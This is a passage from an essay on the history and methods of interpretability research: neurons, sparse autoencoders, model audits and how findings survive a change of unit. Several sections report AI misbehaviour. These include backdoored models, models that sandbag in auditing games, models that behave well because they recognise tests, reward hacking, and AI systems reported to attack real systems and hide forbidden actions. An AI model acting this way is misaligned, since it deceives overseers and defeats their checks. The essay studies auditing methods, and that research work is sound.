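Neurons also have an advantage for finding what finetuning changed, because the finetuned model has the same list of neurons as the original. Shone and Dunlap compared neurons one by one in models trained to have backdoors, models that misbehaved broadly after narrow training, and models that had picked up traits from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The finetuned models reused functions that neurons already had, and an auditor could use the changed neurons to help find the hidden behavior. Likewise, when Zhou and colleagues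 retrained a vision network, nearly all the labeled neurons kept their concept or moved to a similar one. These results suggest that a catalogue of a model's neurons could stay useful after finetuning.

These models may be unusually easy to audit. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that narrow finetuning biases a model's activations so strongly that simple tools can reveal the subject of the training. They suspect overfitting, because mixing ordinary text into the training data largely removed the bias. They therefore warn against treating such models as realistic stand-ins for broader finetuning. Successful audits of these models are also weak evidence that any particular unit helps, since comparing activations before and after finetuning may be enough.

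Shone and Dunlap's last test concerns unlearning, which trains a model to forget hazardous knowledge. Developers usually judge it by whether the model now fails questions on the subject. Shone and Dunlap examined public models trained to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. For the methods that generalize, they compare the mechanism to a backdoor, in which certain inputs seem to trigger the failure. A model can fail the questions whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden, so examining its neurons adds something to the test score. Another check is to retrain the model briefly and see whether the answers return, which is a baseline that requires no unit of analysis.

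### Assessing models before and after release

In its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, Anthropic used the whole activation vector at one token position as the unit, rather than a neuron or a direction. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe these vectors in words in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of the model learns to turn a vector from the residual stream into a short text, and another learns to rebuild the vector from that text. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction.

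During the audit, these descriptions indicated that Claude sometimes treated a conversation as a test without saying so. Training rewards a description only for helping to rebuild the vector, not for being true, so the team checked its findings with other methods. On a benchmark of deliberately misaligned models, AI agents that used the descriptions outperformed the baselines. The agents could also succeed without the training data that three of the teams in the auditing game had relied on.

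Anthropic uses dictionary features in its safety work too. According to Der, Kamath and Thompson's *Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders*, researchers typically start from a worrying transcript and look for important features active in it, such as features for distress or for recognizing an evaluation. They can then use those features as probes on other transcripts or trace them in attribution graphs. Researchers also still build probes to monitor for known problems. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating at its task.

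### Late baselines and the case for discovery

SAE researchers were slow to make these comparisons. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni's team observes that most studies had judged SAEs by indirect measures such as reconstruction error. Some practical results were promising, including one in which SAE features helped remove bias from a classifier. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* points out that each of these studies examined a single example, and that their baselines varied in rigor. The team also recounts in *Takeaways* that it had wanted SAEs to outperform the baselines and repeatedly thought they had, until it worked harder on the baseline and the advantage disappeared. By contrast, Shone and Dunlap compared neurons with both simpler and trained methods in their first report on safety uses.

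Defenders of dictionaries reply that most of these baselines need labels, which nobody can collect for an objective nobody has suspected. Smith and colleagues accept this argument and still recommend SAEs for exploring unexplained behavior. A fair baseline for discovery is therefore another discovery method, such as semantic search, questioning the model or reading the training data. By that standard, SAEs have a modest record. They beat semantic search on some prompts in the auditing game, but the team without SAEs also succeeded.

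Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) later ran a harder game in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Auditors examined five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. The auditors questioned the models, inspected their internals and trained them further, but could not reliably tell which ones were hiding their abilities.

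## The field's own record: what researchers said when they changed units

Poor results on safety tasks are one reason researchers have given for moving away from SAEs. Essays, surveys and laboratory announcements contain many more reasons for changing direction. They are good evidence of what people said and when, but weaker evidence of what caused the changes. Authors write with hindsight, often to recommend their current work, and people rarely announce that they have stopped studying something.

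### Sharkey's two waves

Lee Sharkey, who coauthored one of the two studies that brought SAEs to language models, argues in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) that the field inherited its framework from computational neuroscience and connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units. Bereska and Gavves, among others, think the field has no settled framework. According to Sharkey, researchers in those older fields already held that networks represent things, that a representation can spread over many neurons, and that several representations can be added together in the same neurons. They also used similar methods. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel worked out what single brain cells respond to, much as interpretability researchers now collect the examples that most activate a neuron. Neuroscientists also ablated parts of brains, by cooling or burning them, to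 see what would stop working.

Sharkey describes two "waves", each with its own concepts and its own standards for a worthwhile contribution. The first ran from about 2012 to 2021. Some deep learning researchers doubted that networks contained any structure a person could understand, so documenting some was itself a contribution. Polysemantic neurons then caused a crisis, which ended when researchers adopted the superposition hypothesis in 2022 and dictionaries soon afterwards.

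By June 2025 Sharkey saw a second crisis. Nobody had a satisfactory definition of a feature, small dictionaries missed some features, and large ones split others. Sharkey thinks the last straw was the DeepMind study in which SAE features did worse than a simple probe at detecting harmful requests.

Two months later, Potts (2025) also called this an awkward time in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, but for a different reason. Potts thought that the field was innovating quickly and accumulating successes, while people responded to its work with skepticism or dismissal.

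Sharkey tentatively suggests that a third wave might come from parameter decomposition, which Sharkey's own team was developing. In theory it would resolve several of the problems with dictionaries:

| Problem with dictionary features | Proposed solution |
|---|---|
| No clear definition of a feature | A feature is a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism |
| Larger dictionaries keep splitting features | The parts must add up to the model's weights, which limits how finely they can divide |
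| Dictionaries miss some features | If the parts add up to the weights, no mechanism is missing |
| Some features need several dimensions | One mechanism can have several dimensions |
| Some features spread over several layers or heads | One part can include weights from several layers or heads |

Adam Shai objected in a comment that Sharkey's argument didn't sound very different from the second wave. Shai rewrote it for an imaginary paradigm called "activation decomposition", in which mechanisms are circuits of activations instead of parts of the weights. The definition of a feature worked just as well in this version. Shai suspected that when people call features fundamental, they often already mean representations that affect what the model does.

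Sharkey replied that the post hadn't called parameter decomposition a new paradigm, or even a new wave, and that the method keeps most second-wave ideas. Shai's rewriting weakens the claim that only parameter decomposition can define a feature, but it doesn't affect the second and third rows of the table. Those rows depend on the weights being a fixed total, and nothing similar limits the number of features in an SAE.

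Shai also asked what difference it makes whether the field has a paradigm. Sharkey conceded that it may not affect what anyone should work on, and that whether the field has one depends on which parent field one chooses. Someone who sees interpretability as a branch of machine learning could reasonably call it pre-paradigmatic.

The return to neurons in 2026 doesn't fit neatly into Kuhn's model, in which a crisis ends when a new framework handles the anomalies better. Cammarata now thinks that the best-known mixed neuron, which responds to cats and cars, was never an anomaly. If that is right, researchers could have resolved part of the first crisis by re-examining the old examples, without changing units.

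### Histories that start elsewhere

Sharkey's first wave consists mostly of work on image models. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had their own tradition, which Saphra and Wiegreffe describe as participants in *Mechanistic?* (2024). Wiegreffe had coauthored the 2019 reply in the dispute over attention weights.

NLP researchers were publishing studies of linguistic structure in neural networks by 2016, and they held their first dedicated workshop, BlackBoxNLP, in 2018. By 2020 they had used probes, attention maps and directions, and had linked single neurons to sentiment, syntax and bias. That year Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, then the main way of explaining image models. Studying circuits was new in computer vision, but when Olah's group turned to language models in 2021, its goals and methods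 largely continued existing NLP research.

The two communities had little contact. Until mid-2023, the newcomers shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing because it might speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers didn't know this work existed, and popular guides for beginners often began their reading lists with work from 2021 or 2022. Saphra and Wiegreffe say the newer work's account of induction heads went beyond earlier studies because it explained how pairs of heads interact.

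The divide matters for any history of units because polysemantic neurons may have ended a period for the researchers Sharkey describes, but NLP researchers had been using neurons alongside probes and attention maps for years. They also had their own criticisms of single-neuron studies, such as that a large model is more than the sum of its parts.

Mueller and colleagues begin their history in 1986 and attribute many of the changes to the size of networks. In the 1990s, researchers extracted rules or decision trees from networks small enough for a person to check. Larger networks produced more rules, and the results became too complicated to read. Visualization became popular in the 2000s. The transformers of 2018 and 2019 were also too large for the older ways of studying neurons, so researchers turned to probes. They then began to doubt whether models use the information that probes detect,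 which encouraged the move to causal methods.

Rule extraction is an early example of research that faded without anyone refuting it. Rules that correctly described a small network in 1990 still describe it, but few people now have a use for that network.

Mueller and colleagues recommend choosing a unit to suit a study's purpose. Whole layers are a good starting point when researchers don't know where a computation happens, and they can be enough for editing a model, but they can't explain how the model represents information. Neurons and heads suit an exhaustive search, while directions and larger subspaces suit concepts spread over many neurons. If this is right, using several units at once isn't a sign of crisis, and a unit's failure at one purpose is little evidence against findings made with it for another. Mueller and colleagues still want new units, especially nonlinear ones, and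 standard tests for comparing units.

### Two laboratories change their priorities

On December 1, 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues announced that their team had given up its main goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting from a safety problem, choosing a measurable task that stands in for it, and trying the simplest methods first. For example, the task might be to find a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model.

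The team gave two main kinds of reason. Models now showed behaviors such as reward hacking and recognizing tests, which researchers could study directly. The team was also disappointed with progress on reverse-engineering, its own and other people's. Dictionaries still left a large error, other parts of a model could take over when researchers removed one, and most existing techniques worked poorly on long chains of reasoning and on models acting as agents.

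The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, measuring progress by how well they reconstructed activations with few active features. It thinks in hindsight that this measure was a mistake, because nobody knew what a given amount of error meant for understanding a model. It learned more from practical tasks and decided to make SAEs a lower priority. The team still considers them powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but not useful enough to justify the work the field was putting into them.

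The announcement opens with an example from Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, apparently because it recognized them as tests. When Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not produce a better one.

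This example shows how hard it is to infer causes from stated reasons. In a footnote, the DeepMind team says the case wasn't crucial to its change of mind, which came from many projects together. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the announcement, Nanda called some case studies "pretty influential". Both statements may be true, but a historian couldn't tell from them how much any one result mattered. The team also denies that it changed course to prove its usefulness to Google. The denial is evidence of what the team believes about its motives, but an outsider has no good way to check it.

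One commenter objected that researchers who ask in advance how their work will have an impact may miss the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have predicted what their theories would be used for. The DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but claims that too many already do. It says its own members disagree about how many should.

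Anthropic announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand models fully by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how they interact. Over the past year it had moved toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also took up new research that describes a model's thinking at other levels of abstraction. The descriptions of whole activation vectors by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are one example of work that doesn't begin by listing a model's parts.

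Lindsey says safety work increasingly needs interpretability. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading its written reasoning may reveal less. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which Lindsey considers a natural question for interpretability.

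### What the laboratories set aside

Both teams made a complete account of a model's parts a lower priority. Neither showed that such an account is impossible, and the DeepMind team says it can't rule out success with more time and investment. The team answers "maybe" to the question of whether it is just giving up, and accepts that in a technical sense it is.

A partial account is often enough to explain why a model did something, but it is much less useful for showing that a harmful mechanism doesn't exist. That was one reason Elhage and colleagues wanted a complete list of concepts. Ten days before Lindsey's announcement, Shone and Dunlap reported on another Anthropic blog that neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work had assumed. If they are right, a complete catalogue of readable parts may have become more feasible just as the interpretability team moved away from the project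 that most needed one.

DeepMind's advice would also make it harder to find out which older results still hold after a change of unit. Its list of promising areas excludes toy models and very small language models such as GPT-2 small, because their quirks may not appear in larger ones. Projects on these models need a stronger justification. This is reasonable for a team that wants to affect future models, but GPT-2 small is one of the few networks in which researchers have reanalyzed earlier findings in a new unit.

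Other researchers continue the older program. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work on it full-time. The entry lists DeepMind's announcement among the critiques of the approach.

### Why findings disappear without a refutation

A few laboratories strongly influence what others study. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that Anthropic's work often becomes a focus for the whole community, and they list eleven follow-ups that appeared within about a year of its first SAE results. Goodfire and Anthropic also organized the August 2025 meeting on the field's next five years, for which Potts was writing. It is well documented that a laboratory can start a wave of work. Other researchers may also stop when the laboratory does, as DeepMind urged them to, but that is conjecture.

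Commercial interests may add to this influence. Cammarata and Sharkey both work at Goodfire, and The Information has reported talks between the company and OpenAI. A deal could draw people toward neurons or parameter decomposition, and away from dictionaries, for reasons unrelated to the evidence. This is speculation, and the reported talks don't show that anyone has dropped a finding for commercial reasons.

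Findings may also become harder to use when tools change. The clearest case is OpenAI's *Microscope*, since the newer catalogues of dictionary features don't help anyone check a claim about a neuron shown there. It is unclear whether this is why people stopped making such claims, because they had already begun to doubt that neurons were a good unit.

Another possible explanation is that researchers get little credit for rechecking old work. DeepMind's announcement offers some indirect support for this by telling researchers that less explored settings are more interesting, and that it is much easier to have a large impact with reasoning models than with SAEs. Someone who follows this advice will rarely return to a result from 2019. But Cammarata's essay was largely a recheck of old examples, and according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*,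 one researcher called it a major moment in scientific history. Rechecking can bring attention when it overturns something famous, but, as a guess, it may not when it only confirms an old label.

Some results never enter the formal literature. The improved lens by Ayonrinde and Lindsey appears in a series of updates that Anthropic asks readers to treat like preliminary experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting. Anthropic says some of these results will probably never become papers. This lets researchers share ideas early, but if a result later fails, there may be no paper to correct, and its authors can stop mentioning it.

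The best-documented problem is that researchers don't know about earlier work. Nanda's 2022 guide to the field credited activation patching to Meng and colleagues' 2022 study of facts in language models, but Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two groups had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. They also quote a colleague who joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". In 2023 the NLP researcher Yonatan Belinkov complained that one paper on controlling language models had ignored about five years of relevant studies, including direct precedents and better baselines.

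Polysemantic neurons are a similar case. Neuroscientists had observed brain cells with what they call mixed selectivity since perhaps 1998, and they already used sparse coding, the idea behind SAEs. Sharkey finds it curious that interpretability researchers treated such neurons as a crisis when neuroscience had long accepted them. Yet Sharkey doubts that knowing the older literature would have saved a huge amount of time, and thinks interpretability has since become a better source of ideas than neuroscience.

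## How a finding can outlast its unit: arguments about inference

Researchers sometimes overlook an earlier result because of its wording. For example, a claim about a neuron and a claim about a dictionary feature can describe the same regularity. To tell whether they do, researchers need to know what each claim predicts and which rival explanations the evidence rules out.

### Several explanations for one network

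In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues describe a tiny network that copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two units, A and B. It outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Suppose we test each possible circuit by switching off everything outside it. A alone, B alone, and the two together each reproduce the output for both inputs. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle which one to choose, because A and B are the same size.

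Setting one unit by hand separates the candidates:

| Test | Network's output | Circuit with A only | Circuit with B only | Circuit with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, B set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both units matches the network in every row. In general, we can treat an explanation e, in any unit, as a way of predicting what the network does on some input or after some intervention. Its error over a set of such questions q is

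$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[D(\text{network}(q),\, e(q))\right]$

where D measures how far the predicted answer is from the real one. Adding questions can eliminate explanations that had fitted perfectly, but it can never create new ones.

The problem also occurs in trained networks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". The researchers tried every possible circuit and found 85 that reproduced the output perfectly. They could interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates in an average of 536 ways.

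The researchers also worked in the other direction, from two candidate algorithms to neurons that might carry out each step. This test was stricter, because swapping activations between runs had to change the network's output exactly as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed, with 159 perfect matches between their steps and groups of neurons. Intervening doesn't always settle the question this clearly.

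The counts overstate the number of competing explanations. Six hidden neurons form only 64 possible groups, so some of the 85 circuits must contain the same neurons and differ only in their connections. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, but training a network on up to four tasks at once lowered the number. A language model is far larger but also does far more, so these results don't show how many explanations would fit one of its behaviors.

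A circuit that reproduces a network's output isn't necessarily how the network performs the task, though this is a common inference. Arora and colleagues could reproduce subject-verb agreement with either a circuit of neurons or a circuit of SAE features, and a high score for one is not evidence against the other. For some purposes this doesn't matter, since two circuits may predict the model's behavior equally well. But someone who disables one circuit to prevent a harmful behavior needs to know whether another can also produce it.

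### Comparing a result with a random network

The salmon in the title comes from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain areas that seemed to respond, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. Interpretability researchers can make the same mistake. If they test 10,000 neurons and accept any result that chance would produce 5% of the time, about 500 neurons will pass even if none is related to the concept.

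Méloux and colleagues turn the comparison with untrained networks into a statistical test. If T is the method's score on the real network and B is the number of networks with random weights, the p-value is

$p = \dfrac{1 + \text{number of random networks scoring at least } T}{B + 1}$

With 100 random networks, none of which reaches T, p is 1/101, or about 0.01.

One test compared probes on BERT with probes on random networks. At every layer of BERT, probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat those on random networks only in the middle layers. The comparison shows how much training has added, so the other layers may still contain information about parts of speech. Even a random network gives each word its own vector, from which a probe can learn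 which words are usually nouns.

The right comparison depends on the claim. Comparing a trained network with one that has random weights tests whether a result depends on training. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated AlexNet's activations to test whether neurons are better than other directions. Méloux and colleagues also want researchers to repeat an analysis with different seeds, data and settings, and to report how much the result varies. They say that if several explanations fit equally well, all of them should be reported. They exempt exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses.

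Comparison with random networks is a weak test, though. It would expose a method that finds plausible features where nothing has been learned, as SAEs sometimes do. But in the tiny network, the circuit with only A would probably outperform most random networks and still be incomplete.

### Treating the unit as a hypothesis

Researchers often choose a unit first and then assume that the behavior is organized in that unit because their method found something there. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the unit as a hypothesis that other units might refute. This is one of a series of questions they think researchers should ask, and return to as evidence comes in. Many of their examples come from neuroscience:

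| Question | Example |
|---|---|
| How much does the result depend on how we measured it? | Activation patching can give different results when researchers corrupt the prompt differently |
| Does another unit explain the behavior better? | In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode what task an animal was doing after excluding the selective cells |
| Does the system use the information? | Much of the human visual system carries information about an object's category, but only some of it predicts how people categorize the object |
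| What does the part do? | Silencing one brain region disrupts a zebra finch's song at once, but finches recover from permanent damage to it |
| How do the parts depend on one another? | In mice, activity that prepares a movement recovers quickly if researchers silence one side of a brain region, but not if they silence both |
| What stays the same under other conditions? | The algorithm of a circuit can outlast the heads that carry it out |

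Experiments on finches show why researchers can't infer what a part does from the effect of removing it. Suddenly silencing a brain region also disrupts the circuits that receive its signals, so the immediate effect is larger than the region's own contribution.

The advice is sensible, but it is based on examples, and nobody has shown that studies that follow it produce longer-lasting findings. Researchers who look for what stays the same may also find that the most stable description is too vague to use, as with the subspaces that SAEs share across seeds.

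Joshi and colleagues go further and argue that findings need causal support to generalize. They want researchers to specify the quantity they are estimating, the interventions that would test it, and the alternatives their evidence can't exclude. Suppose all the positive reviews in a dataset are about films and all the negative ones are about restaurants. A unit that tracks sentiment then looks the same as one that tracks the topic, however many such reviews the researchers collect. Joshi and colleagues compare such cases to two iron filings, one magnetized, that look identical until someone holds a magnet near them.

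They also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take about half of them to mean more than the evidence supports. They judged this from verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely, so the result is better evidence of ambiguous wording than of false findings.

Taken literally, the argument is too strong. Smith and colleagues' probe for harmful requests relied only on correlations, yet it worked almost perfectly on new kinds of request. Causal evidence also isn't always enough. Joshi and colleagues themselves cite model edits that stop working when someone rephrases the question. The better argument for causal claims is that they help researchers anticipate failures. Researchers who know that a probe tracks sentiment rather than topic know which changes should be harmless, but if they don't know why it works, they can't tell which change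 will break it.

### What survives a change of theory

Philosophers of science have long debated what lasts when scientists replace a theory. One answer, structural realism, is that we should believe what a successful theory implies about relations, but not necessarily what it says about the things related. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) credits John Worrall with reviving this view in 1989. In the nineteenth century, Augustin-Jean Fresnel explained light as vibrations in a solid ether. James Clerk Maxwell's theory replaced the ether with an electromagnetic field, but Worrall argues that much of Fresnel's mathematical structure survived.

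Part of the phlogiston theory survived even though phlogiston doesn't exist. Chemists once thought that burning releases this substance. They classed burning, breathing and the calcination of metals as one kind of process, and the smelting of ore as its reverse. Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory classes them the same way.

The activations of InceptionV1's curve detectors change in a regular way as a curve rotates, whether researchers describe the detectors as neurons, dictionary features or a loop.

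The mathematician M. H. A. Newman argued that Bertrand Russell's earlier version of structural realism is either trivial or false. If we know only that some relation gives a set of things a certain structure, we know little more than how many things there are. For example, any three objects can stand in some order. To learn more, we have to specify the relation, such as order by weight, and then we know more than structure. Votsis replies in *Is Structure Not Enough?* that Newman didn't show that purely structural claims are uninformative.

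Interpretability has a problem much like Newman's. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Sutter and colleagues that methods for matching an algorithm to a network can, in general, find a match even in a random network. A flexible enough mapping can make almost any network appear to have the right structure. Finding "the same structure in another unit" is therefore informative only if researchers restrict the mapping and specify what they measured and changed.

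### An invented example: "neuron N detects deception"

Suppose researchers find that the passages that most activate neuron N are about people lying, and conclude that the neuron detects deception. This example is invented.

The claim is ambiguous. N might respond to text about lies, to a user who is lying, or to the model's own intention to mislead someone. It is also unclear whether N affects what the model does.

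To make the claim testable, the researchers collect 500 questions that the model answers correctly when simply asked. They then put each question into a game that the model wins if the user ends up believing a wrong answer. In the game, the model answers falsely 40% of the time. The researchers can now restate the claim without mentioning a neuron:

1. On these inputs, a certain reading taken just before the answer is usually higher when the model goes on to answer falsely than when it answers truthfully, with an AUROC of 0.9. The reading stays low for honest mistakes and for stories about liars.
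2. If researchers intervene to hold the reading at its average for truthful answers, false answers fall from 40% to 15%. Doing the same to 99 randomly chosen units never lowers the rate below 36%.
3. The outputs that change are mostly true answers instead of refusals, and accuracy on ordinary questions falls by less than one percentage point.

The reading could be N's activation, a position along a direction, the strength of a dictionary feature, or a measurement of an attention head's output. Substituting random units for random networks in the earlier formula gives the intervention a p-value of 1/100. But if the researchers chose N because it had the largest effect among 10,000 neurons on the same questions, they are repeating the salmon mistake. They should choose N using some of the questions and test it on the rest.

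The restated claim might still be wrong about deception. If the reading is just as high when a user asks for a wrong answer as a joke, it tracks deliberate falsehoods, whether or not they mislead anyone.

| What changes | What still holds | What to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| The unit, in the same model | The questions, and the 40% rate of false answers | The reading, the intervention and its side effects, with random units of the new kind for comparison |
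| The same model, after further training | The test procedure | Whether the model still knows the answers, how often it misleads, and all three parts of the claim |
| A different model | The test procedure | The same things, after a new search for a unit, because N has no counterpart with the same number |
| The prompts, such as a new language or longer tasks | The results on the old prompts | All three parts of the claim on the new prompts |

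The finding about N can still hold if a dictionary feature fails these tests, because the feature may be a worse reading. If N and the feature both pass, the researchers should also hold both readings fixed at once. If that reduces false answers much more than fixing either one alone, the model may have two routes to the same behavior, like A and B.

Some findings would lose their main content if researchers restated them as claims about inputs, interventions and outputs. Such a claim could preserve the fact that InceptionV1 detects curves, but not Olah and colleagues' explanation of how its weights do it. To keep that explanation, researchers would have to analyze the weights again in terms of the new unit.

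### Storing findings for reuse

Researchers also need to find earlier results. Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, complain that many results stay in the notebooks of individual studies. They propose a standard record for each part of a network, listing the part's name, associated concepts, the other parts active with it, its statistics, and suggested settings for changing it. People can then search the records in ordinary language.

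They tested the records on an image generator, an image classifier and GPT-2 small. In the classifier, they searched for filters, the convolutional counterpart of neurons, associated with a particular class. Amplifying eight of these filters switched the classifier's answer to that class in 76.3% of trials, compared with 6.7% for random filters. Choosing filters directly from the raw statistics worked in 58.9% of trials, so most of the improvement over chance came from the measurements rather than the records' format. In GPT-2, a search that returned 30 of the 144 heads included five of seven known members of the name circuit, compared with about 1.5 expected from a random choice.

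These records make findings easier to reuse within one network, but each record describes a numbered part of that network. The field for related parts also lists correlations rather than causal links. For the deception finding to outlast neuron N, its record would need to include the questions, the game, the intervention and the random controls, and list N only as the first unit that passed the test.
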